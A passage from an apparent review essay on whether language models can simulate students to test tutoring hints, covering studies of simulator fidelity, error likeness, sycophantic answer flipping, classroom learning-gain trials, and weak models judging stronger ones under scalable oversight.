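In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained simulators of individual people (30 chess players, 15 learners of English and 15 mathematics students). They gave each simulator two scores. *Behavioral fidelity* is how closely the simulator's own answers and mistakes match those of the person it represents. *Guidance responsiveness* is how readily it changes a wrong answer in the direction the guidance points.

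One student rarely produces enough data to train a model. Half of the English learners in the source collection, for example, had written three essays or fewer. Yang and colleagues therefore trained a 4-billion-parameter model in two stages. They first trained it on many students at once, using 100,000 records from 100 chess players, 7,800 from 200 English learners and 23,400 from 200 mathematics students. They then made a separate copy for each person and trained it on that person's records alone: 1,000 for a chess player, 73 for an English learner and 153 for a mathematics student. Some records contained only a problem and the person's response, while others contained a wrong response, a piece of guidance and the corrected response.

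In chess, fidelity is the share of positions in which the simulator picks the move the player made. In mathematics, it is the share of multiple-choice questions on which the simulator picks the student's answer. In English, it measures how closely the simulator's essays match the learner's overall error rate and mix of error types. Yang and colleagues compared StudentSim with GPT-5.4 role-playing a student and with a simpler baseline. The chess baseline was Maia2, which predicts human moves from the position and the player's rating. In the other subjects, the baseline was the 4-billion-parameter model before training.

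| Subject and score | Baseline | GPT-5.4 | StudentSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, fidelity | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.51 |
| Chess, responsiveness | 0.27 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| English, fidelity | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| English, responsiveness | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Mathematics, fidelity | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Mathematics, responsiveness | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.92 |

The chess results show why it helps to keep the scores separate. Maia2 plays much more like a particular person than GPT-5.4 does, but it can't read text, so explanations can't change its moves. GPT-5.4 usually follows advice, but its move before advice is less likely to match the player's. In one position, three players made three different moves. Maia2 predicted the same move for all of them, GPT-5.4 got all three wrong even though it was given each player's recent games, and the three StudentSim models got all three right.

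StudentSim's lead in fidelity is smaller in the other subjects. In mathematics, it matched the student's chosen option on about 26 more answers than GPT-5.4 did, out of roughly 990. Some matches are also easy to get, because when the student was right, a capable model matches them just by solving the problem.

A more basic limitation of the responsiveness score is that Yang and colleagues compare the simulator's revised answer with the correct one, such as a chess engine's best move, and not with what the student did next. For chess and mathematics, they had no student response to compare it with, because a language model wrote the guidance afterwards and the original student never saw it. A score of 0.91 means that the simulated players found the recommended move 91% of the time after reading the guidance. Real players might have found it 50% of the time. In that case, a simulator scoring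 0.50 would be more realistic than StudentSim, despite its lower score.

They chose this target because they wanted simulators that could help train a tutor, as they later did for chess, and a tutor can't learn anything from a simulated student who ignores advice. The choice is reasonable, but it means the high scores don't support the claim that each simulator revises its answers the way the student it simulates would.

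It is also unclear how StudentSim would react to bad advice. The guidance in its training records always pointed to the correct answer, so the model had no examples of students who were misled by a wrong hint or misunderstood a good one. A simulator trained this way might learn to treat guidance as a cue to produce the right answer. If used to validate hints, it could then approve bad explanations, as GPT-4 did.

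### Do models make the same mistakes as students?

Universities keep large collections of students' faulty code, so researchers can study in detail how closely simulated programming errors resemble real ones. Keramati, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models*, asked five models to write faulty solutions to 37 beginners' exercises. They compared these with about 74,000 faulty programs from 410 students at Virginia Tech. For each model-written program, they found the most similar student program and counted the changes needed to turn one program's structure into the other's. With their best prompts, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok Code Fast 1 came within about 16 changes on average, while GPT-5's average never fell below 80.

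Two annotators then judged 401 programs without knowing who or what had written them. They attributed 84% of Claude Sonnet 4's programs to students, and Keramati and colleagues conclude that the model's errors are "functionally indistinguishable" from real ones. The figure doesn't show this, because the researchers don't report how often the annotators correctly identified students' programs. If the annotators attributed nearly every program to a student, the 84% would be very weak evidence that the errors are alike.

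Other results point to clear differences. The annotators rated the model's errors as more authentic than the students' own, by 4.27 to 3.78 on a five-point scale. They also sorted the errors into types:

| Type of error | Students | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty condition | 24.9% | 46.4% |
| Boundary or off-by-one error | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Misunderstanding of the problem or method | 14.6% | 16.8% |
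| No single named type | 28.3% | 7.1% |
| All others | 20.1% | 6.6% |

The "no single named type" category includes programs with several bugs at once and programs that take the wrong approach. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote few of these, partly because the prompt asked for exactly one logical error. Its bugs were clean and isolated, like textbook examples, which is probably why they seemed so authentic. But the messier programs may matter most for a hint system, and an instructor who calibrated a validator on model-written bugs would be testing it mainly on the easier cases.

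In *Teaching Language Models How to Code Like Learners*, Koutcheme, Leinonen and Hellas compared how models and students change their programs over successive attempts, using submissions from a Python course at the United States Air Force Academy. A model read a student's first attempts at an exercise, with the automatic grader's comments, and then wrote as many as five more, stopping early if it solved the exercise. GPT-5-mini solved exercises in so few attempts that it produced a counterpart for only 34% of the students' remaining submissions. Two small Qwen models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, produced counterparts for 53% and 57%, and for up to 98% and 96% after training on other students' logs.

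The small untrained models also came closer than GPT-5-mini to the students' grades and code. Koutcheme and colleagues suggest that small models make genuine mistakes that happen to resemble students' mistakes, while a stronger model falls back on expert solutions. This is some of the best evidence that a weak solver might resemble a novice, but it isn't quite a direct test, because the prompt told every model to act as a first-year student. The untrained models also failed about as much as students did but didn't improve like them. Students' grades rose gradually and then jumped near the end, while the models' grades stayed roughly the same at every stage. The larger of the two untrained models matched the students more closely, so the weaker model wasn't always the more realistic one. The test also provides little evidence about students who give up, since 981 of the 1,000 series ended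 in a perfect grade.

Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025) tested weak solvers more directly in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* They had models answer 3,202 multiple-choice questions from six subjects, including mathematics, biology and physics. Each question had three wrong options, and they knew how many students had chosen each. When a model was wrong, they checked whether it had picked the most popular wrong option among students. A random choice among the wrong options would match it a third of the time.

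| Model | Questions answered wrongly | Chose the students' most common wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.5 billion parameters | 56% | 52% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 39% | 51% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 18% | 59% |
| Qwen, 72 billion | 14% | 59% |

All the models tended to choose some of the same wrong answers as the students, and may have shared some of their misconceptions. But the weaker models' mistakes were no more like the students' than the stronger models' were. Llama was wrong about as often as the average student (39% against 39.5%), yet its wrong answers were among the least like the students'. Weaker models differ from stronger ones mainly in making more mistakes. The comparison is imperfect because a strong model is wrong only on a small set of difficult or unusual questions.

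An agreement of 50% to 60% may also be better than it looks, because students don't all choose the same wrong answer either. In an example that Liu and colleagues use to explain their method, 30%, 20% and 15% of students choose the three wrong options, so only 46% of those who get the question wrong choose the most popular wrong answer. The result depends on the format, however. When the models scored the text of each option separately instead of choosing a letter, agreement fell to between 39% and 44%. Choosing from three wrong options is also a much simpler test than writing a program, where there is no fixed list of possible mistakes.

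Weaker models have an advantage in predicting which questions students will find hard. In *Take Out Your Calculators*, Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) had models simulate classrooms of students at four ability levels answering 631 questions from the US national mathematics assessment. The simulated success rates correlated with the real ones at up to 0.75, 0.76 and 0.82 for grades 4, 8 and 12. Google's Gemma models, which were relatively weak at mathematics, did better than stronger Llama and Qwen models. But weakness alone doesn't explain the difference, because Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-8B solved similar shares of the questions (83% and 81%), yet their correlations for grade 8 were 0.72 and 0.44.

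A model can also be too weak to simulate a learner. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) points out that the questions such a model fails may be unrelated to the ones people find difficult.

Strong models do better when the prompt describes one specific misconception. In *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?*, Yeltekin and Bauer (2026) took 30 documented misconceptions about Python, such as the belief that `and` always evaluates both of its operands, and asked 13 models to answer 60 questions as someone with the relevant misconception would. Claude Opus 5 chose the intended wrong answer 97% of the time, while Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters did so 38% of the time and usually gave the correct answer. The general 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 succeeded 87% of the time, but the version trained on code succeeded only 45% of the time. The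 coding version would start out with the misconception and then switch to solving the problem.

A strong model can therefore work out what follows from a false belief when someone states the belief. Scarlatos and colleagues' simulators had to guess what the student believed, so their results don't contradict this. Yeltekin and Bauer used no student data, so they tested whether models can follow a description of a misconception, not whether students who hold it would answer the same way. Training is another way to give a model a false belief. *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2026) defines a "novice student" model that must acquire a single algebra misconception and still reason correctly on problems the misconception doesn't affect.

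### Does a validator need a likeness?

A simulated learner might validate hints well even if its own mistakes and style are nothing like a student's. It starts from the student's mistake, so it contributes only a reaction to the help. The check works if the learner succeeds more often with good explanations than with bad ones. Judging by the experts' ratings, the weak solver in the 2023 study met that standard reasonably well on the algorithm programs, though nobody had tried to make it realistic.

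Yuan and colleagues want evaluators to choose measures that fit the purpose of the simulation. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* cites an argument by Li and Ji that researchers should judge simulations by their effects. StudentSim's chess results also show that likeness to real learners isn't enough, because Maia2 has high fidelity but would be useless for checking a hint.

A simulated learner can correctly show whether a hint helps even if its success rate differs from a real student's. Suppose a hint raises a student's chance of fixing a bug from 20% to 50%, and a model's from 50% to 80%. The model is a much better programmer than the student, but its improvement still correctly indicates that the hint helps the student. The check fails when a hint helps only one of them.

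A simulated learner's reaction still has to depend on what the help says, but Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, found that role-played students' reactions often do not. They told models to act as a student who had given a certain wrong answer to a mathematics problem, then gave the student one of three kinds of feedback. *Targeted* feedback addressed the misconception behind the answer. *Misaligned* feedback addressed a different but plausible misconception. *Generic* feedback said only that the answer was wrong. For example, a child who calculates 82 − 25 as 63 has subtracted the smaller digit from the larger in each column. Feedback about borrowing is targeted, while advice about some other arithmetic error is misaligned.

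Do and colleagues expected a realistic student to correct the answer mainly after targeted feedback. They measured this with a *selective flip score*:

S = F_T − ½(F_M + F_G),

where F_T, F_M and F_G are the shares of answers that the simulator corrects after targeted, misaligned and generic feedback. A score of 1 means that it corrects its answer only when the feedback is relevant, and 0 means that relevance makes no difference on average. The results for three of the seven models on arithmetic problems were:

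| Model | Targeted | Misaligned | Generic | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73% | 68% | 59% | 0.09 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 91% | 89% | 73% | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-4B | 94% | 93% | 92% | 0.01 |

After almost any criticism, the models stopped simulating a learner and solved the problem. Asking them to consider whether the feedback was relevant barely changed the scores.

This would be a serious fault in a hint check. Generic feedback is similar to the condition without an explanation, in which the learner knows that the program has a bug but not what it is. If Llama-3.1-8B succeeded at the rates in the table and made ten independent attempts per set, Phung and colleagues' rule would release targeted feedback in about 81% of rounds and misaligned feedback in about 73%, so the check would hardly distinguish between them.

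GPT-3.5 often repaired the string-merging program alone, but never when given GPT-4's wrong explanation. This large difference from Do and colleagues' results probably has less to do with role-playing than with the difficulty of the task. Their models could solve most of the arithmetic problems themselves, so they didn't need the feedback. The models were also given only the student's wrong answer, not the misconception behind it, so they had little to guide them in imitating the student.

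Training can make a simulator more selective. Do and colleagues trained on examples of the desired behavior written by GPT-4o-mini, which raised the score by up to 0.56. But the examples follow the researchers' idea of how a student behaves, which is debatable. They assume that a student who hears only "that's wrong" should not find the right answer, yet real students sometimes spot a slip as soon as they know there is one. For a hint validator, comparing targeted feedback with misaligned feedback is more useful than comparing it with generic feedback.

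When an instructor tests whether a weak solver accepts wrong explanations, some of those explanations should describe a bug other than the one in the code. If these help the solver nearly as much as a correct explanation does, it is unsuitable as a simulated learner, even if its code looks like a beginner's.

A solver that passes this test can still fail to flag hints that are correct but too advanced for students. GPT-3.5 was trained on a great deal of text about Python, so it can handle the phrase "pass-by-reference behavior" in the palindrome hint, but a student in the third week of a course may never have seen it. The competence paradox therefore applies to weak solvers too, because a model can be bad at finding bugs and still know all the vocabulary. The experts in the 2023 study found every hint written with the best prompt easy to read, so their data contain no example of this failure.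 Adak and colleagues note more generally that a simulator can sound realistic and still react unrealistically to help. GPT-3.5, by contrast, does not imitate the way students talk, and only students' own results can show how closely its reactions match theirs.

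## Whether help that works on a model works on people

A simulated learner is a good stand-in for students if the hints that help it most also help students most. Adak and colleagues call this *interventional fidelity*, meaning that a simulated learner should change after different tutor actions as a real one would.

No published study appears to have tested whether feedback that helps the simulated learner in Phung and colleagues' 2023 method also helps students. Phung and colleagues compared their validator's decisions with experts' ratings and did not involve students in the evaluation. The available evidence is partial and usually comes from studies that used a different kind of simulated learner or a different measure of success.

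### What a direct test would need

A direct test would give the same hints to students and to the simulated learner. Researchers might take ten faulty programs with four hints each. Some of the hints should be ones the validator rejected, to check whether it was right to reject them. For each program, researchers would assign students at random to one of the four hints or to no hint. A week later, the students would repair a new program with the same kind of bug, this time without help.

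That gives three numbers for each hint: the simulated learner's gain, the students' gain on the program itself, and the students' gain on the later program. The group without a hint is the baseline for both student gains. The question is whether the simulated learner's gains rank the 40 hints in roughly the same order as the students' gains.

With 50 students in each group, the test needs 2,500 attempts, or 500 students who each repair five programs. If about half the attempts succeed, each hint's measured gain has a standard error of ten percentage points. Even if the true gains were identical for students and the simulated learner, with a standard deviation of 15 points, the measured gains would correlate at only about 0.46 when the simulated learner made ten attempts with each hint and ten without, as in the 2023 system. With 100 attempts in each set, the correlation would be about 0.75.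 A test should use many model attempts, which are cheap, because a perfect simulated learner could look mediocre with only a few.

The later program would probably need more students, because one hint about one bug is unlikely to have a large lasting effect. Some of the rejected hints would also mislead students. Researchers could reduce the harm by running the test outside a graded course and explaining every bug at the end.

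A simpler trial would give half a class hints that had passed the validator and the other half unfiltered hints, then compare their exam results. This would show whether the filter is worth using, but not whether it ranks individual hints correctly. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* recommends a similar design for tutoring in general, in which each student receives one kind of support for several months and then takes an external standardized test.

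Researchers who build simulators know that what helps a model may not help people. Yang and colleagues call a controlled study with real students under matched guidance a natural extension of their work.

### The closest comparisons

*ParaStudent* (2025) comes closest to testing this for programming. It simulates how novices revise their code after feedback from an AI tutor, and compares the simulated reactions with real ones. The paper tests whether the simulator's scores can distinguish sequences of work in which students engaged more with the feedback from those in which they engaged less. ParaStudent's advantage over models only prompted to act as students was clearest for successful uptake, meaning the student applied the feedback correctly.

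The prompted models responded to the feedback with related edits, but their revisions succeeded too often and lacked the students' gradual trial and error. A validator built on such a model would tend to overestimate how much students could do with a hint. ParaStudent suggests using its scores to decide which feedback an instructor should review first. This is more cautious than releasing or withholding hints automatically, and it fits the evidence, which concerns whether students used the feedback, not whether they learned from it.

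*Learning Engagement Assistant (LEA)* (2026) compares simulated tests of a whole tutoring system with its use by real students. The simulation was accurate for the chat mode, which looks up course material and answers a question in one turn. It overstated how well the tutor mode worked, because a good average score hid problems that appeared when students with less knowledge used it. It understated how well the quiz mode worked. The simulated score for how well questions matched the intended concepts was 0.751, below the target of 0.80, but students thought the match was better than that. The simulation also failed to reveal a fault that made the quiz repeat questions, although two participants noticed the repetition.

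These errors went in both directions, so a developer couldn't correct them by making the threshold uniformly stricter. The failure in tutor mode is more worrying for hints, because students with little knowledge most need hints that work.

### Predicting students' ratings

*How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can predict what students think of feedback. In the study, 321 first-year high-school students in Japan answered multiple-choice biology questions and read model-written feedback on their answers. The 222 pieces of feedback were written in six styles, such as emphasizing keywords, giving concrete steps or praising the student. The students rated each piece on a three-point scale for six criteria, including how easy it was to understand.

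Six models then predicted the ratings. The researchers averaged the real and predicted ratings for each combination of style and criterion and compared the two sets of 36 averages. In the table, a correlation of 1 means that both sets are in the same order, and 0 means that their orders are unrelated. The last column shows what happened when the prompt included real students' personality traits:

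| Model | Correlation | Average error in points | Correlation with personality traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.16 |

The smallest model had the lowest average error but almost no ability to rank. Its ratings were middling, so they were never far off, but they didn't distinguish good from bad. A simulator can therefore match students' average results closely and still be useless for choosing between hints.

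Even GPT-5's correlation of 0.64 is weak evidence that it can choose the better of two particular hints. Each average covers many pieces of feedback, and a model can get part of the order right by knowing that students rate, say, trustworthiness higher than new knowledge. When the researchers compared predictions with individual students' ratings, many of the correlations were only about 0.1. Giving the models six of the same student's other ratings as examples raised the best correlation to 0.48.

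The models were also consistently biased toward thorough feedback, rating it higher than the students did. GPT-5's average rating differed from the students' by at least one point in 65 cases, and it was higher in all of them. In 29 of those cases, the feedback was in the style meant to cover everything needed to reach the answer. Some models' justifications for high ratings cited agreement with the teacher's explanation, which the models had not been given.

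The models in this experiment acted as judges. A simulated learner attempts the task instead of rating the feedback, so it may avoid the bias toward thoroughness. But it may have a similar bias, because a language model can use every detail of a long explanation that a student would stop reading.

### Repeating teaching experiments with a model

In *Evaluating and Optimizing Educational Content with Large Language Model Judgments*, He-Yueya, Goodman and Brunskill (2024) asked whether a model could reproduce the results of experiments on real students. They first tried simulated learners, telling models to act as a student who knew nothing about systems of equations, showing them a video transcript a few sentences at a time, and giving them a 14-problem quiz. GPT-4 solved about 40% of the quiz after six sentences. No beginner learns that fast, so the researchers switched to asking a model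 to predict students' scores.

GPT-3.5 received a description of a student's skills, the teaching material and a test problem, and estimated the probability that the student would solve it. The researchers collected these estimates for 120 invented eighth-graders and checked them for two known effects. In the *expertise reversal effect*, detailed guidance helps beginners but does little for more advanced students or even hinders them. An experiment with 42 students at a Sydney girls' school had found that the less knowledgeable half did better after studying worked examples than after solving problems alone, while the other half did equally well with either. In the *variability effect*, varied problems help students who study worked examples but not those who solve every problem themselves.

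GPT-3.5's predictions showed both patterns. Its training data probably included descriptions of these experiments, but He-Yueya and colleagues wrote new materials on a different mathematical topic and never named the effects in the prompts. The result shows that GPT-3.5 could apply two famous findings to new cases, but not that it could predict the result of an experiment nobody had run.

They also had GPT-4 write worksheets to maximize GPT-3.5's predicted scores, then asked people with teaching experience to compare ten of the worksheets. After excluding those who failed an attention check, they had ratings from 56 people. The predictions and the teachers' preferences correlated at 0.66, but with only ten worksheets the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.91. Teachers often saw no difference between worksheets with predicted scores from 60 to 90.

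One published worksheet had a predicted score of 87 out of 100, even though none of its three problems, about zoo animals, theater seats and flowers, has a whole-number solution. Each problem came with the equations already written out. In the first, a zoo has 29 giraffes and zebras, and the number of giraffes is two more than three times the number of zebras, which gives 6.75 zebras. A simulated learner that worked through the problems might have exposed the mistake, which is an advantage of attempting a task over judging it.

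The expertise reversal effect is also a reason to doubt that hints ranked by how much they help a model would fall in the same order for beginners. If GPT-3.5 behaves like an advanced learner, a step-by-step explanation may help it little, even though a beginner needs every step.

### Good ratings without better learning

Experts and students can agree about which system gives better hints. Dekeling also had 28 students use the Kotlin hint system, half with GPT-4o and half with the seven-billion-parameter model. On five-point scales, the students gave GPT-4o higher average scores for every quality they rated, including 3.64 against 2.93 for not being misleading and 3.21 against 2.64 for suggesting a suitable next step. The experts also saw the largest gaps on these two qualities. But the study compared only two systems, and agreement about average quality doesn't imply agreement about each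 hint. Preferences may also depend on things that automatic scores leave out, as *Chain-of-Hints* found in a study with 41 participants.

Neither group's ratings establish that a hint improves learning. Brown and colleagues cite earlier research in which students found hints with explanations more helpful and easier to interpret but did not necessarily perform or learn better with them.

Pardos and Bhandari (2023), in *Learning gain differences between ChatGPT and human tutor generated algebra hints*, measured learning directly with 77 participants. ChatGPT wrote some of the hints and human tutors wrote the others; 70% of ChatGPT's hints passed a manual quality check. Scores rose in both groups, but the gain was significantly larger with the human hints, and only that gain was statistically significant on its own. On one of the two topics, however, the ChatGPT group started near the top of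 the scale and had little room to improve. Later results are more favorable. Adak and colleagues count a 2024 study by Pardos and Bhandari among several controlled studies in which tutoring by language models improved learning.

### Fixing the task and learning from it

The simulated learner's gain measures performance on the current exercise while help is available, whereas learning is what a student can do later without help. One can rise while the other falls, as Bastani and colleagues (2025) found in an experiment with high-school mathematics students in Turkey.

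*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a study by Bastani and colleagues in which about 1,000 students practiced either with unrestricted access to GPT-4 or without it. The students with GPT-4 did 48% better in practice but 17% worse on a later exam without help. A validator that used only practice results would have chosen the version that reduced learning. The study also tested a version that gave hints designed by teachers instead of solutions. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, report that students with this version scored 0.18 standard deviations higher on the later test than those with the unrestricted version.

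However, help from AI doesn't usually reduce learning. Contractor and Reyes gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Half could use AI. On an unaided test immediately afterwards, the students with AI access scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, whose average was 56.3%. A week later, they were still 3.9 points ahead. Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 other studies and found an average benefit of 0.19 standard deviations, with a 95% interval of 0.08 to 0.29.

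Students' results seemed to depend on how they used the AI. Those who had it write for them submitted essays that graders rated 1.5 standard deviations above the control group's, but their unaided essays a week later were rated 0.14 below. Students who mainly asked for explanations had almost no advantage on the first essay but did better on the tests, including the later one. These comparisons are weak by themselves because students chose how to use the AI and, judging from the percentages, only about seven used it purely to write. But Contractor and Reyes also found six experiments that randomly assigned students to more guided or less guided use of the same tool. In four of them, steering students toward thinking for themselves raised later test scores.

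Students can misjudge the effect. Those in the control group estimated that AI access would have raised their score on the later test by 25.5 points, more than six times the measured effect. Those with access estimated 3.0 points, which was close. A student's enthusiasm for a hint system may therefore be a poor guide to how much it teaches, particularly before they have tried it.

For programming hints, Marwan and Price, in *iSnap*, compared performance and learning in the same class. iSnap adds hints to a programming environment in which beginners build programs from blocks. An algorithm compares the student's program with correct solutions and suggests the next change, along with a short explanation and a question about why the change is needed. The hints don't come from a language model, but the classroom experiment is close to what a test of model-written hints would require. Some students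 could get hints over several weeks, others couldn't, and everyone later worked without them:

| Measure | With hints | Without hints |
|---|---|---|
| First in-class exercise, average score | 92.0% | 76.9% |
| Second in-class exercise | 92.2% | 84.3% |
| Third in-class exercise | 91.9% | 93.6% |
| Homework with hints available, average time | 43 minutes | 62 minutes |
| Later homework, no hints for anyone | 97.8% | 94.0% |
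| Later test, no hints for anyone | 86.7% | 87.8% |

Combined in-class scores were about eight points higher with hints (p = 0.04), and students with hints finished the first homework faster. Neither the test nor the later homework showed a significant difference. Only 53 students took the test, so the true effect on test scores could plausibly be anywhere from about seven points worse to five points better. Scores on the later homework were so high that they had little room to improve. The hints helped with the exercises, but any effect on learning was too small for this experiment to detect.

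Marwan and Price review earlier studies with similar results. Hints from a Python tutor called ITAP were nearly as good as human-written ones, but students who received them learned no more than students who didn't. In another experiment, feedback about specific misconceptions improved scores on an immediate test but not on a delayed one. So a test given right after the exercise can also make feedback look more helpful than it is.

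### A hint that passes and one that fails

The palindrome program can illustrate both kinds of error. Suppose GPT-4's explanation and hint both just told the student to pass `S.copy()` to `reverse`. GPT-3.5, which repaired the program twice in ten attempts without help, would now repair it every time, and the system would release the hint. The student makes the change, and the tests pass. A week later the same student writes:

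```
old = scores
scores.sort()
print(old, scores)
```

They want to print the scores in their original order and then in sorted order, but the program prints the sorted list twice. The cause is the same as before, since `old` and `scores` are two names for one list. But the hint never mentioned that, and nothing in the new program looks like a call to `reverse`. The student does no better than someone who got no hint the first time. The hint's gain was 80 points for the simulated learner and zero for learning. (The experts' rubric would have rejected this hint for giving away the fix.)

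Now suppose the hint is to print `S` and `rev` just before the comparison and run the program on "hq". A beginner who does this sees `['q', 'h']` twice. They expected `S` still to be `['h', 'q']`, so they learn that `reverse` changed the original list, as well as a way to find other bugs.

In the 2023 system, GPT-3.5 has to return a repaired program without running it first, so it might add the print line and leave the bug in place. If it still succeeded twice in ten attempts, the rule would reject the hint, because there would be no measured gain and the success rate would be well below 50%. This would happen only if the simulated learner received the hint itself, as in one of the variants Phung and colleagues tested. In the main system, it receives a longer explanation instead, and if that named the bug, the hint would probably pass. A simulated learner that could run code and read the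 output would be a fairer test of hints that tell students to investigate.

### Ignored hints, effort and emotion

A simulated learner always reads the hint, but many students don't open one. In Marwan and Price's course, a button offering a hint appeared when the system detected that a student was struggling. On a given exercise, between 42% and 52% of the students who saw the button opened at least one hint. Students followed 77% to 88% of the hints they opened on three of the exercises, but only 45% on the third in-class exercise, a guessing game.

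The students often had good reasons for not following the hints. Some hints for the guessing game suggested a different approach when the student's own would also have worked, and others concerned a part of the program the student hadn't reached. When asked to explain one suggestion, a student replied that it was unnecessary because the code already worked. A simulated learner whose prompt tells it to follow the explanation would be less likely to object.

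When students ignore some hints, the average benefit of each hint falls, and the ranking of hints can change too. Suppose one hint raises success by 50 points when a student follows it, but only 40% of students do, for an average benefit of 20 points. Another raises success by 30 points and 80% of students follow it, for an average of 24. The second hint is better for the class, but a simulated learner that follows every hint would benefit more from the first. A hint's length, tone and timing could all change how many students follow it without affecting the model's success.

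A student may also give up after two attempts, whereas the simulated learner makes all ten however frustrating the task is. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* cites three experiments in which AI assistance improved people's performance on mathematics and reading tasks but made them less persistent when they later worked alone. But students in Contractor and Reyes's experiment enjoyed the task about 11% more with AI access, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance. A hint that makes a student more willing to continue may be valuable even if it barely helps with the current bug.

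In a study cited by Yang and colleagues, teachers found simulated students too attentive and emotionally flat. Real students can have good help and hardly use it. Adak and colleagues cite research in which long-term access to Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, did not automatically lead to substantive tutoring conversations. They also cite an experiment in which students found a conversational tutor, Ruffle&Riley, more engaging than reading but did not learn significantly more in the short term. Engagement and learning therefore need to be measured separately, and a simulated learner's success rate does not measure either of them.

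## Whether weak models can judge the outputs of strong ones

Phung and colleagues could have skipped the repair attempts and asked GPT-3.5 whether GPT-4's explanation was correct. That would take one output instead of twenty, and it could also be used for essays and history questions, not just programs. Whether it is a good idea depends on how well a weaker model can judge a stronger one's output. Most research on this question comes from outside education. It is part of the work on *scalable oversight*, the problem of how people or weaker models could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

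A weak model can do three things with a strong model's output. It can give a *verdict* (right or wrong), write a *critique* that identifies a flaw, or *use* the output to produce something that a computer can test. For example, GPT-4 explained the string-merging program by attributing its bug to a line of slicing that was correct. To give the right verdict, GPT-3.5 has to detect that the explanation is wrong. To write a useful critique, it also has to identify the order of the strings as the real bug. To use the explanation, as a simulated learner does, GPT-3.5 only has to follow it. It changes the slicing, the program fails the tests, and the failure counts against the explanation even if GPT-3.5 didn't detect the mistake.

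A judge can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at another. If 90% of the explanations are good, a judge that approves everything gives the right verdict 90% of the time but finds no flaws. RealCritic found that a critique can also reach the right verdict through faulty analysis.

### Checking and producing

The usual reason to think a weak model can judge a stronger one is that checking an answer is often easier than producing it. Checking a completed Sudoku grid only requires confirming that each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes contains the digits 1 to 9, while solving the puzzle may require trying and abandoning many possibilities. This helps a weak judge only if the answer contains something the judge can test, and the judge tests it instead of solving the problem again.

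Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 models on nine sets of problems. They measured *verifier gain*, the share of answers accepted by the verifier that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. Gains were larger for mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles than for questions that depend on factual knowledge.

A proof with explicit steps suits a weak judge well, at least in principle. Here is a well-known false proof that 2 = 1:

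1. Let a = b, where b is not zero.
2. Then a² = ab.
3. Subtracting b² gives a² − b² = ab − b².
4. Factoring gives (a − b)(a + b) = b(a − b).
5. Dividing by a − b gives a + b = b.
6. Since a = b, this means 2b = b, so 2 = 1.

Line 5 divides by a − b, which is zero. A judge can find this mistake by comparing each line with the one before, even if it cannot prove anything itself.

Longer proofs are harder to judge even when every step is simple. A judge that wrongly objects to 2% of valid steps would reject about a third of correct 20-step proofs. If a proof overlooks a case, every line may still be valid, so the judge has to notice the missing case.

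Models also don't always check the steps. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers on 12 benchmarks. The judges tended to write their own solution and compare it with the answer they were judging. As problems got harder, the judges' own solutions were more often wrong. When judges rejected correct answers to hard problems, their reasoning contained a wrong solution of their own 39% of the time. A judge that solves the problem itself loses most of the advantage of checking an answer over producing one.

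A factual claim, such as that gallium melts at about 30 °C, has no steps for the judge to check. Without a reference book, the judge must already know the melting point. Lu and colleagues conclude that judging such answers takes essentially the same knowledge as giving them. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) reports that judge models were more accurate on questions they had answered correctly themselves, though this may be partly because some questions are easier both to answer and to judge.

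Explanations of bugs contain both kinds of claim. A judge can trace the palindrome program line by line, but whether `reverse` changes the caller's list depends on a fact about Python. A judge that can run code could check this with a short test.

### Persuasive wrong answers

In the influential paper *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues used a weak model to train a strong one rather than to judge it. They trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as the much older GPT-2, and GPT-4 did not simply copy the many errors in those labels. On language tasks, it typically closed about half of the gap between the weak model and GPT-4 trained on correct labels. When the researchers also rewarded confident predictions, it closed nearly 80%. If the weak model were 60% accurate and GPT-4 trained on correct labels were 90% accurate, these results would correspond to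 about 75% and 84% accuracy. No method worked consistently, and the results were especially poor for predicting which chatbot responses people prefer.

A model in training can learn a general pattern from many labels even if some are wrong. In a hint check, however, each wrong verdict means that a student either gets a bad hint or misses a good one.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, directly tested judges' verdicts on two-option questions from nine datasets. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro argued for the answers, and the judges included three weaker models: Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. In *consultancy*, the strong model argues for one answer and the judge can question it. In *debate*, two copies of it argue for opposite answers. The judges also answered the questions without help.

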